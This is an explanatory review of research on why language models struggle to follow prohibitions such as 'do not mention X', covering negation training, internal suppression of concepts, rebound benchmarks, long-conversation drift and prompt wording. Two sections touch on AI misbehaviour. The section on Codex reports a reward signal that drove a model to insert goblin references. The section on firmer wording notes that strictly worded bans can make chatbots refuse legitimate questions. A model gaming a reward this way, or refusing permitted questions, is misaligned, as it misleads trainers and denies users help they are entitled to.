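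### Training a stronger "not"

If negation shifts the logits in the right direction but not far enough, one remedy is to train the model to shift them further. Yoon and colleagues call their version Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It takes the logits z for the first token of the answer and exaggerates the change that negation already makes:

z_target = z_plain + β·(z_negated − z_plain), with β ≥ 1

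The method uses the smallest β that puts another token ahead of the original answer by a margin of α·m. The researchers set α, and m is the gap between the two highest logits on the plain question, so a more confident answer requires a larger correction.

Suppose that Madrid has a logit of 10 and Paris 6 on the plain question, and that negation changes these to 8 and 7, so Madrid still has the higher logit. With α = 0.5, Paris has to lead by half the original gap of 4. Doubling the change (β = 2) produces this lead, with a target of 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris. If Madrid had started at 14 and negation had produced the same shifts, β would have to be 4.

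The model then learns to reproduce the target probabilities on negated questions, with a penalty for changing its behaviour on plain ones. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B this way on questions from one benchmark, PopQA, and compared the result with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specified replacement answer, unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs that rank the replacement above the original. In this table, variety is the share of answers other than the most common one.

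| Training | Changed answers, PopQA | Changed answers, other five | Right kind of answer, other five | Variety, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 100.0% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

All four methods mostly stop the repetition, but the standard ones have worse side effects. After unlikelihood training or DPO, the model often gives the wrong kind of answer, and after supervised fine-tuning it relies on a few stock replies. ALiT largely avoids both problems and lowers the model's average score on four general benchmarks only from 78.0 to 77.7 percent.

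For ALiT, Yoon and colleagues also break down the results by whether the original answer matched the model's favourite reply. They report that the answer changed in 67.1 percent of cases where the two differed and 40.2 percent where they matched. Any weighted average of these rates would be below the 85 percent in the table, so the breakdown must be wrong or cover different cases.

ALiT strengthens negation in general, not just for particular concepts. If it carried over to instructions such as "do not mention X", it would be a way to improve them rather than a reason to avoid them, but Yoon and colleagues didn't test such instructions. The model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, barely changed, from 80.2 percent before training to 80.4 percent after.

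### Whether the two accounts conflict

Zhou and colleagues attribute failure to a separate shortcut that overrides the result after the model's middle layers have processed the negation properly. Yoon and colleagues instead attribute it to the negation mechanism itself, which they say is often too weak or promotes the answer it should exclude.

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. "Not an amphibian" points to other groups of animals, such as mammals, so the model has a concept to construct. "Not the capital of Spain" still calls for a city, and no everyday concept means "cities other than Madrid". Zhou and colleagues also used models without instruction tuning, while Yoon and colleagues used instruction-tuned models.

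The explanations may also overlap. If a late attention head keeps attending to "Spain" and making "Madrid" more likely despite the negation, Zhou and colleagues would call it a shortcut, and Yoon and colleagues would call it insufficient suppression. Switching the head off should help in either case. Both groups studied Llama-3.1-8B, one in its base version and the other in its tuned version, so running both sets of tests on the same prompts would be a feasible way to settle whether the explanations overlap.

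They do disagree about how important suppression is. The measurements of Yoon and colleagues are more informative here, because they record how much an intervention changes the probability of an answer. A named ban also resembles their task more closely in one respect, since it excludes one item and usually leaves many others of the same kind. But a named ban puts the excluded item in the prompt, and their questions don't. If models depend on suppression when they obey a ban, the suppression has to overcome both the model's original tendency to produce X and whatever naming X adds to that tendency.

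### Telling a model not to think of something

A model can leave X out of its answer and still represent X internally. Anthropic tested this in two papers by giving Claude models a version of the white bear instruction.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The experiment measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations during copying and a concept direction for that word, with directions for other unrelated words as a baseline.

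In the main example, "aquariums" was strongly present about two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1's layers when the model was told to think about it. When the model was told not to, the word's presence was much weaker but still slightly above zero. The results varied considerably with the word and the sentence. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as directly telling the model to do so. Other prompts that only placed the word in a positive or negative phrase produced a smaller difference or none, so the models were responding to more than the tone of the surrounding words.

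The later paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adds a condition with no instruction about the concept. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an activation would tend to make the model say, now or later in the text:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, and W is the model's final conversion into logits. The matrix J describes how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix.

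Again the models copied unrelated text. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" came top of the readout across a range of layers. Over many trials, the researchers compared instructions to think about X, instructions to ignore X, and no instruction:

- With no instruction, X almost never appeared in the readout.
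- With an instruction to think about X, it appeared in a substantial fraction of trials.
- With an instruction to ignore X, it appeared much less often than that, but more often than with no instruction.

Just mentioning X could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it, and "Don't think about X" suppressed it less than "ignore" did. This is the priming and backfire pattern, measured in the model's internal representation instead of its answers. The researchers compare this with the white bear effect, and their design includes the uninstructed condition that Wegner's original experiments lacked.

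The test is sensitive because, in the trials about concepts, a single appearance at the top of the readout, at any layer and any position, was enough to count. An ignored concept could therefore count even if it appeared only briefly. The paper also reports that "damn" sometimes appeared in the readout when a model failed to suppress a thought as instructed. This hints that the model detects its failure, a little like Wegner's monitoring process, but it isn't evidence that a search for X causes the failure, as his theory requires.

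None of this made the models write the wrong words. In the citrus example, the readout switched to the next piece of the sentence in the last few layers. In the earlier paper, the word's representation also faded in some models, including Opus 4 and 4.1. Even when these models had been asked to think about the word, its representation fell to the baseline by the final layer and had practically no effect on the copied text.

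An internal representation can also have little effect on what a model says. The Jacobian lens paper splits concept directions like those in the earlier experiment into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of a direction's variance, yet it had far more influence on the model's answers. In one test, a model was asked to think of, say, a sport, and its choice was then replaced with another. Swapping the readable parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainders. A slight similarity to "aquariums" under "don't think" may therefore lie mostly in the remainder, which hardly affects what the model says.

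Even the readable part affects the answer only at points where the concept could fit. When the researchers added the representation of "lightning" to Sonnet 4.5's activations at the user's message, the model reported lightning when it had to name an injected thought, but didn't mention it earlier in the reply. A model copying a sentence has no such point, because each next word is nearly certain. "Stanford" would fit at many points in a free conversation about universities, so an active representation could matter more there. Neither copying experiment measured its effect in free conversation.

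## What happens when text separates the ban from the answer

An operator's ban may appear thousands of tokens before the reply it governs, and both the prohibition and the priming could weaken over that distance. The ban would work better later in the text if the priming fades faster than the prohibition, and worse if it fades more slowly.

Mann and colleagues designed their white bear study around the amount of text between the ban and the answer. Wegner used "rebound" to mean the surge of bear thoughts after people stopped suppressing them. Mann and colleagues use it to mean a rise in the probability of X while the ban still applies. They treat the intervening text as a model's version of mental load. If the analogy is right, longer text should weaken the ban's effect and make X more likely.

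### ReboundBench

Their dataset, ReboundBench, has about 5,000 templated prompts. Each one sets a topic, bans a common noun and adds further text. One prompt asks for a text about farm animals, bans sheep and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. The added text has between 0 and 1,024 tokens and is of one of three types:

- Semantic text stays on the topic without naming X.
- Syntactic text is grammatical but has little content.
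- Repetition restates the surrounding text, again without naming X.

Each prompt has a neutral version that leaves out the ban and so never mentions X. The researchers tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. At least five of the nine have no instruction tuning. The researchers recorded the probability of X as the next token at the end of the prompt, without having the models write answers.

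They define two measures. The first uses surprisal, −log₂ p, which rises by one bit each time a probability halves. Text length enters as a percentile ℓ, from 0 for the shortest texts a model received to 1 for the longest. The surprisal difference is

Δs(ℓ) = log₂ p(X | ℓ) − μ_base

where μ_base is the average of log₂ p(X) over prompts with the longest texts (ℓ ≥ 0.95). Mann and colleagues call a positive value rebound. They assume that the ban has worn off by the end of the longest texts, so that μ_base reflects the natural probability of X.

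The second measure, the suppression score, compares prompts of the same length L with and without the ban:

S(L) = mean[log p(X | neutral, L) − log p(X | ban, L)]

A negative score means that X is more likely with the ban than without any mention of it, which is backfire.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose that "sheep" has the following probabilities, with two possibilities for the neutral prompt:

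| Prompt | No added text | 1,024 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| With the ban | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Neutral, case A | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Neutral, case B | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The surprisal difference with no added text is log₂(0.8 / 0.1) = +3 bits in both cases because it doesn't use the neutral prompt. The suppression score is log₂(0.2 / 0.8) = −2 in case A, where the ban quadruples the probability, and log₂(1.6 / 0.8) = +1 in case B, where the ban halves it. Case B could easily arise, since a request to write about farm animals makes sheep likely at once, and the model may have less reason to mention them after a thousand tokens of other text.

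### Results by text and model

Mann and colleagues report rebound in nearly all the models. Outside GPT-OSS-20B, the surprisal difference mostly peaked at 12 to 20 bits, and a rise of 17 bits multiplies a probability by about 130,000. To measure the total rebound, they took the area under the positive part of the curve. Because ℓ runs from 0 to 1, this area is also the average rebound in bits over all text lengths:

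| Model | Semantic | Syntactic | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The paper concludes that semantic text causes the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. The averages follow this order (2.7 bits for semantic text, 2.2 for syntactic text and 1.5 for repetition), but only four of the nine models do. On-topic text may also keep X likely even without a ban in the prompt.

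The averages are much lower than the peaks because the rebound disappears early. In every row but one, the surprisal difference fell to half its peak at a percentile between 0.04 and 0.23. If the lengths were 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 in equal numbers, half the rebound was gone within about four tokens. The analogy with mental load predicts the opposite. The surprisal difference averages zero at the longest texts by definition, so a rebound that starts out positive has to shrink eventually. The NeurIPS abstract nevertheless claims that rebound "intensifies with longer or semantic distractors". The eScholarship abstract keeps the claim about semantic text but drops the one about length.

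GPT-OSS-20B is the exception, with almost no rebound. With repetition, even its peak is negative, so X was less likely near the ban than after the longest text. A ban that works at first and then wears off would produce this pattern. The researchers suggest that synthetic training data or the model's architecture may explain this, but they did not test either idea.

Mann and colleagues also looked for a link between rebound and how sharply a model separates neutral from negative statements about X. They measured this polarity separation as the log-probability of a neutral continuation minus that of a negative one. It was largest in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (11.3 bits) and Bloom-560M (10.1 bits), and it correlated at about 0.44 with how long the rebound lasted. They suggest that models with finer representations of meaning may be less able to suppress a concept. With nine models, however, the 95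 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.85, so there may be no link.

### Recency without a ban

The main result is that X is more likely just after the ban than a thousand tokens later. But any prompt that mentions X might show the same decline, with or without the word "not", because writers tend to reuse a word soon after they last used it. *A Model of Lexical Attraction and Repulsion* (Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty) found that words in *Wall Street Journal* articles were most likely to recur about 25 words after their last use. The chance then fell and had levelled off by about 400 words. A model trained to predict such text may learn a similar curve.

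Language models show a related effect with grammar. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) tested whether a sentence raises the probability that a GPT-2 model assigns to a later sentence with the same structure. The first sentence appeared at different positions in a context of fixed length, and its effect was much stronger when it was close to the second.

Distance doesn't always have this effect, though. In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) gave GPT-2 a short story in which Mary writes down a list of nouns and later reads it again. When 26 tokens separated the two lists, the repeated nouns had about 2 percent of their original surprisal, and the result was nearly the same with 435 tokens. The model can evidently retrieve a word over that distance when the context signals that the word will recur. ReboundBench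 prompts don't signal that X will recur, so a decline over distance is more plausible there.

The suppression score would rule out some of these explanations, because it compares a ban with a neutral prompt of the same length. But none of Mann and colleagues' tables includes its values. Two tables contain regressions of the surprisal difference, and they list only how the models differ from Bloom-560M (GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, is 10.7 bits lower). They omit the coefficients for text length and text type, which the researchers name as the ones of interest. The third table gives the peaks, persistence and areas, which are also based on the surprisal difference.

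Even a negative suppression score would not show that the negation is the cause. The neutral prompt never mentions X, so the score combines the effect of mentioning X with the effect of banning it.

The size of some peaks suggests a further problem with the baseline. Bloom-560M reached 28.4 bits with semantic text. Since no probability exceeds 1, the average log-probability it gave X after the longest texts must have been −28.4 or lower, or less than one in 350 million. Bloom's vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens, so choosing a token uniformly at random would produce X more than a thousand times as often. Such a low probability is implausible for a common noun in a text on a related topic. More likely, X didn't fit grammatically where many of the long texts stopped, and part of the apparent rebound would then result from where the researchers measured X's probability.

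Ramnauth and Scassellati included prompts that mention X without banning it, though only short ones. Besides checking the answers, they trained classifiers to detect the concept from the model's activations. The concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, somewhat harder when the prompt banned it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. At the last position of the prompt, the signal under a ban peaked in the first four layers and then faded, while the signal after a request stayed high through the later layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that stronger white bear effects might still appear when a model has to suppress a concept over a longer text.

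### Copy suppression and the attention heads

Some parts of a language model counteract repetition, whatever the instructions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one attention head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7, whose main job is to make the model less likely to repeat an earlier word. The process has three steps, here for the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", which already appears in the text.
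2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the first "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The head lowers the probability of any earlier word that the model is about to repeat, although Mann and colleagues describe it as acting on forbidden words. Suppressing these repeats accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on ordinary web text. After "do not mention sheep", it would presumably suppress "sheep" just as it would after "I like sheep". The head can therefore reduce priming without detecting a ban in the prompt.

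This makes their own search for attention heads harder to interpret. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they switched off more than 1,000 heads one at a time and recorded how much the logit of X changed. Between 15 and 20 heads accounted for at least 80 percent of the total rebound effect, and the largest individual effects were about 4 logits. Early layers mostly lowered this logit. The strongest heads in both directions were in the middle layers, with suppressors around layers 8 to 13 and amplifiers around layers 12 to 17.

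The researchers interpret this as the model first trying to obey and then partly reversing course. The experiment shows that these heads affect X, but doesn't show that they respond to the ban. Liu and Chu found that, with no ban present, 2 to 4 percent of heads produced a good share of the rise from repetition, and 15 to 20 heads is a similarly small fraction of the total. The amplifiers could be ordinary copying heads, and some of the suppressors could be copy suppression heads. Repeating the test on prompts that mention X without banning it would show which heads respond to the negation.

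Switching off heads one by one can also mislead, because other heads compensate. McDougall and colleagues found that when they disabled heads that copy a name, copy suppression heads had less copying to counteract, so they suppressed the name less. This explained 39 percent of the compensation in one task. An amplifying head may therefore matter more than its individual score suggests.

### Bans in long conversations

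Research on conversations has mostly found the opposite problem, in which models become less likely to follow the prohibition. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models investigate a simulated server fault. At the second turn, each model read a file with five bans, such as "never use bullet points", and three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report that tested all eight rules.

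Four models have results for each rule. In ordinary conversations, with 30 runs per model at each length, they complied with two of the bans as follows:

| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | No "however", lowest at any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 33% | 20% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 27% | 10% | 90% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 60% | 63% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

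Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell sharply in two models, unevenly in a third and not at all in Gemma. All the models almost always obeyed the ban on "however", the only ban on a particular word. Gamage did not run the models without the rules, so it is unclear how often they would have used bullet points or "however" anyway. Bullet points suit long technical reports, and "however" is easy to do without, so semantic pressure could explain the difference.

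Gamage argues that bans decay and requirements persist, because a growing conversation draws attention away from the file. The data only partly support this. Mistral and Qwen always included the incident number, but Qwen ended its reply with a required audit tag in fewer than half the runs at every length. Qwen also obeyed four of the five bans, all except the one on bullet points, at least 90 percent of the time.

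Gamage also points out that a model's earlier replies stay in its context. Each reply that includes the incident number is an example for the next one, but so is a reply that lapses into bullet points. A single violation therefore primes more of them, and would do so even if the instruction never mentioned bullet points.

Other kinds of constraints show the same decline. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark that tests many kinds of constraints over long conversations, most models fell below 60 percent accuracy by turn 50. Every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns, so the models still had it in their context. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes DriftBench, a test in which models violate constraints that they can still restate accurately.

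Gamage recommends restating bans every few turns, at most ten turns apart for Mistral and seven for Qwen. Restating a ban that names the forbidden concept could also prime it again. The repetition should still help if priming fades within a few tokens, as the ReboundBench percentiles suggest, and the prohibition lasts for several turns. It would be safest to restate the ban well before the concept might come up.

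## Newer models, explicit reasoning and the wording of the ban

Rana's one-in-six estimate comes from a model with about 7 billion parameters, and several of the experiments on negation used models without instruction tuning. Larger and newer models might handle "do not mention X" better, and so might an older model with a better-worded ban. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison that runs the same prompts, with and without the ban, on several generations of models. Researchers have instead tested whether models interpret negated sentences correctly and whether they follow prohibitions. Rana treats these as separate abilities, because a model can interpret a ban correctly and still break it.

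### Size and negated sentences

In the early 2020s, negation was a well-known case in which larger models did worse. Jang and colleagues reported this for negated prompts in 2022, and the negation task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks with this property, showed the same trend. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found it again in GPT-neo, an early family of open models. One test used negated statements of fact, like "Ibuprofen isn't a type of …", and measured how likely a model was to continue with a wrong word such as "medicine". The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, did best. A likely reason is that larger models memorise more of their training text and so associate ibuprofen more strongly with medicine, while the negation does little to weaken the association.

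The same paper covered six benchmarks and also tested GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned successor, InstructGPT. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises the results as showing that increasing model size either had no effect or worsened performance, and that only instruction tuning helped.

Recent instruction-tuned models do handle negation better as they get larger, at least on simple sentences. In *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them, with 1.5 to 123 billion parameters. They gave each model a premise, for example that the film *Quay* premiered at a New York cinema, and asked whether a statement followed from it. Each statement came in a plain and a negated form ("Quay premiered in LA", "Quay didn't premiere in LA"). A model that handled the negation correctly would be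 about equally accurate on both.

The table shows how much accuracy fell when the statement was negated in the English, Czech, German and Ukrainian versions. Some premises were factual texts based on Wikipedia, and others were short captions of everyday pictures.

| Model | Parameters | Factual premises | Picture captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | −28.0% | −35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | −7.4% | −15.6% |
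| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | −4.1% | −15.1% |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | −12.6% | −8.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | −8.8% | −11.0% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | −1.7% | −8.0% |
| Mistral | 12 billion | −9.4% | −11.8% |
| Mistral | 22 billion | −4.4% | −18.8% |
| Mistral | 123 billion | −1.9% | −10.4% |

Vrabcová and colleagues report a correlation of 0.867 between model size and robustness to negation. Most of the correlation comes from the factual premises, where the loss shrinks with size in all three families. With the captions, size makes little difference if the smallest Qwen model is excluded, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is hardly better than the 3-billion-parameter one. The captions averaged 14 words in English, compared with 54 for the factual premises, so a model has to fill in more from what it learned in training. Those learned associations may then matter more than the "not",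 much as they did with ibuprofen.

It is also unclear how much of the change since 2023 is due to model size. All nine models were instruction-tuned, and Vrabcová and colleagues mention fine-tuning, better models and simpler test sentences as possible reasons for the difference from earlier results.

The questions about what is *not* the capital of Spain show a similar trend within one model family. Yoon and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 repeated its original answer in 61 percent of cases, the 12-billion version in 53 percent and the 27-billion version in 37 percent. The newer commercial models in their test did no better than the largest Gemma, so a later release date doesn't guarantee an improvement.

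If larger models understand "not" better, the words of prohibition should lower the log-odds of X more. In most of Liu and Chu's results, the mention effect shrinks only slightly with model size, so it would remain. But the stronger ban effect would outweigh it more often, so backfire should become rarer as models grow. This inference draws on two separate lines of research and assumes that a better understanding of negation leads to better compliance.

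### "Should" and "should not"

In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, Elkins and Chun (2026) report what looks like a large backfire effect. Small open models endorsed an act 24 percent of the time when the prompt said that someone should do it, and 77 percent when it said that they should not.

They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford an operation that might save his daughter from a permanent disability, and he has just worked in a shop that would be easy to rob. The prompt then proposed a decision, either that he should rob the shop or that he should not, and the model had to agree or disagree. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the robbery. Their conclusion looks different when one converts the endorsement rates back into the answers that the models gave:

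| Models | Disagreed with "should" | Disagreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 76% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 75% | 34% |
| Four Chinese commercial models | 63% | 21% |

If a model answered consistently, the two percentages would add up to 100. The small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, instead answered "disagree" about equally often to two opposite statements. This doesn't show that they favored robbery. They may have ignored the "not" in both cases, which would mean that most of their answers were against the robbery, or they may have tended to answer "disagree" to any statement.

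So the study measures misread negation, possibly mixed with a habit of disagreeing, not priming. Both versions of the prompt name the act, so there is no base rate from a prompt that leaves it out. "He should not rob the store" is also a claim about a fictional repairman that the model has to give an opinion on, not a ban on anything the model writes.

Elkins and Chun convert the answers so that a model that handles negation properly shows no change when the prompt says "should not". By that standard, the US models, whose endorsement rose from 25 to 34 percent, were slightly more consistent on average than the Chinese commercial models, whose endorsement fell from 37 to 21 percent. Elkins and Chun nevertheless praise the Chinese models as the only group to move in the correct direction.

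Model size does not clearly predict consistency on this task. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) extended the audit to 23 models. They scored each model by how much its endorsement rate varied across four phrasings of the same dilemma, from 0 (no variation) to 1 (complete reversal). The correlation between size and score was weak and could easily be due to chance (−0.26, p = 0.36). Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. The small open models did worst as a group. Elkins and Chun attribute this to less investment in alignment, but the audit didn't vary how the models were trained.

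### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. This might help them follow a ban, because they can restate the rule and check a draft against it. It might also make them more likely to break the ban, because restating the rule usually adds another mention of the forbidden name to the context.

In the audit of dilemmas, reasoning mostly helped. The version of xAI's Grok 4.1 with built-in reasoning scored 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the version without it. The average hides a mixed pattern:

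| Type of dilemma | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Business | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Education | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Science | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Medical | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| War | 0.00 | 0.57 |

On the dilemmas about war, the model went from perfectly consistent to highly inconsistent. Elkins and Chun found smaller gains in other families and advise operators to test each model in its intended use. They caution that the two versions of a model may differ in more than reasoning. Every prompt also told the model to think through the ethical considerations first, so even the versions without built-in reasoning may have reasoned to some extent.

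Candussio and colleagues found that switching on reasoning further improved gpt-oss-20b's compliance in the game of Taboo, which is closer to an ordinary ban. If the model repeated the forbidden words while it reasoned, the benefit of checking must have outweighed any extra priming.

### Firmer wording

Operators often respond to a broken rule by stating it more forcefully. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested this with system prompt rules that conflict with a user's request, wording each rule at three levels of strictness. The second level more explicitly told the model to reject attempts to override the rule. Across 99 scenarios, average compliance rose from 78.3 percent with the simple wording to 93.2 percent at the second level, then fell to 85.0 percent at the third.

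Much of this depended on the model. Qwen3 235B's compliance rose with each increase in strictness, from 33.1 to 70.6 and then 82.0 percent. DeepSeek V3.1 complied in 88.6 percent of cases at the second level but only 41.1 percent at the third. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already complied 98.4 percent of the time with the simple wording and reached 100 percent at the second level. Changing the wording can barely improve such a model's compliance in such conflicts, although the model may still follow the rule less reliably as a conversation gets longer.

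Warning a model about negation can also help with comprehension. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana tested prompts that warn the model about negation and prompts that assign it a persona. These raised overall accuracy by up to 3.17 percent over the strongest alternatives, a small gain compared with the differences in *IH-Benchmark*.

Firm wording can also make a model refuse legitimate questions, which compliance rates don't measure. A chatbot told not to mention Stanford could comply by refusing every question about universities, but it would be useless to a student. *DUET* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark of business prohibitions, including bans on competitors and out-of-scope topics, that counts refusals of legitimate questions as well as violations. It also rephrases the forbidden requests, because a model may detect a banned topic only when the user names it directly.

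### Four ways to word the rule

Prompt writers often hear that they should tell a model what to do instead of what to avoid. For an operator who wants a chatbot to leave out Stanford, the main options are these:

| Wording | Example | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Named ban | "Do not mention Stanford." | Stanford |
| Category-level ban | "Do not mention American universities." | The group to which Stanford belongs |
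| Positive instruction | "Discuss only British universities." | Only what the model may discuss |
| Ban with an alternative | "Do not mention Stanford. Suggest a British university instead." | Stanford and what to say instead |

The experiments on priming and backfire have tested only the named ban in any depth. Rana originally recommended the category-level ban but didn't test it. This wording keeps the exact name out of the prompt, but the category's name may still make its members more likely, as "amphibian" did for "frog" in the models that Zhou and colleagues studied. A category-level ban also forbids names that the operator didn't want to ban, here Harvard and MIT.

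There is more evidence for positive instructions, although most of it is indirect. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) cites earlier research, again on understanding sentences, which found that rephrasing negated inputs in affirmative terms with the same meaning can improve a model's performance.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) studies a case closer to instructions about what to write. Models followed more than 99 percent of coding rules that matched their usual habits, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against those habits. The paper concludes that "use X" appears easier to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because a ban requires the model to suppress a solution it has already activated.

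The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the gap is between familiar and unfamiliar code and may have nothing to do with the word "not". A model that habitually styles web pages one way may fail to follow "use the other way" as often as "do not use the usual way". Semantic pressure is enough to explain the result without priming. The paper also suggests replacing "do not use Y, use Z instead" with explicit steps for Z, but acknowledges that this is untested.

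In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. These models learn mostly from affirmative commands, and a robot told to hand over any tool except the knife may hand over the knife. One model, π0.5, carried out only 2.60 percent of the negated instructions in a simulated benchmark. Li and colleagues added layers that shift the model's representation of a negated instruction towards that of a permitted command. For example, "any food except the chips" becomes more like an instruction to place the hamburger on the plate. The success rate rose to 88.45 percent in simulation, and from 12.4 to 88.8 percent on real tasks.

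The method trains the model to turn a prohibition into a positive instruction, and it works well when the prohibition leaves only a few items, such as a hamburger and some fries. It doesn't transfer easily to text. Almost any sentence complies with "do not mention Stanford", so no positive instruction means the same thing. "Discuss only British universities" rules out Stanford, but it also rules out German universities and, if the model takes it literally, student loans. An operator who wants exactly that restriction loses nothing by stating it positively. Someone who wants a plot summary without the ending can, and probably should, ask for a summary of the first two acts.

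The Pink Elephant example pairs a ban with an alternative. This wording still names the forbidden concept, so it cannot prevent priming, but it gives the model something else to say. This may work, since Yoon and colleagues found that negation succeeds partly by promoting a replacement, and the prompt would supply a suitable one. In people, though, a substitute thought didn't reliably prevent thoughts of the white bear.

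A fair test of all four wordings would change only the wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* does this for rules that a program can check, keeping the task, target, model and settings the same. A test of backfire would also need a prompt with no rule. Small differences in phrasing could also matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a sentence expressed the same negation with a prefix or with the word "not".

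### Goblins in Codex

In April 2026, a ban that named the forbidden concepts attracted public attention. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that OpenAI had posted on GitHub what looked like the whole GPT-5.5 system prompt for Codex, its widely used coding agent. One line, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, reads "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". It makes an exception for creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

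OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company thought this necessary. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or almost 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

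The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had used in training to teach the personality. The signal scored playful answers highly, and in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, it gave higher scores to answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The habit then spread to answers given without the personality. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which answers that often mentioned creatures ended up in the training data for later stages.

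OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins at once. The ban was meant to mitigate a habit the model had already learned in training.

OpenAI gives no figure for how well it worked. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard coded anti goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user, originally quoted by *Wired*, who posted that the goblins continued after the update meant to curb them. If that is accurate, failed suppression explains it at least as well as backfire, since training had made this model unusually likely to mention goblins.

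The other creatures would make a better test of backfire. OpenAI found that raccoons and pigeons were also verbal tics of the model, but they were presumably rarer than goblins. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, so anyone with access to that version could have given it the same coding tasks with and without the ban and compared how often it mentioned pigeons.

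## Subtracting and ablating a concept direction

A written ban, such as the one on goblins in Codex, can change a model's answer only through the text the model processes. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can also change its activations while it writes. To keep goblins out, they would find a concept direction for goblins and reduce the activations along it, so the prompt would not have to mention goblins.

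### Finding the direction

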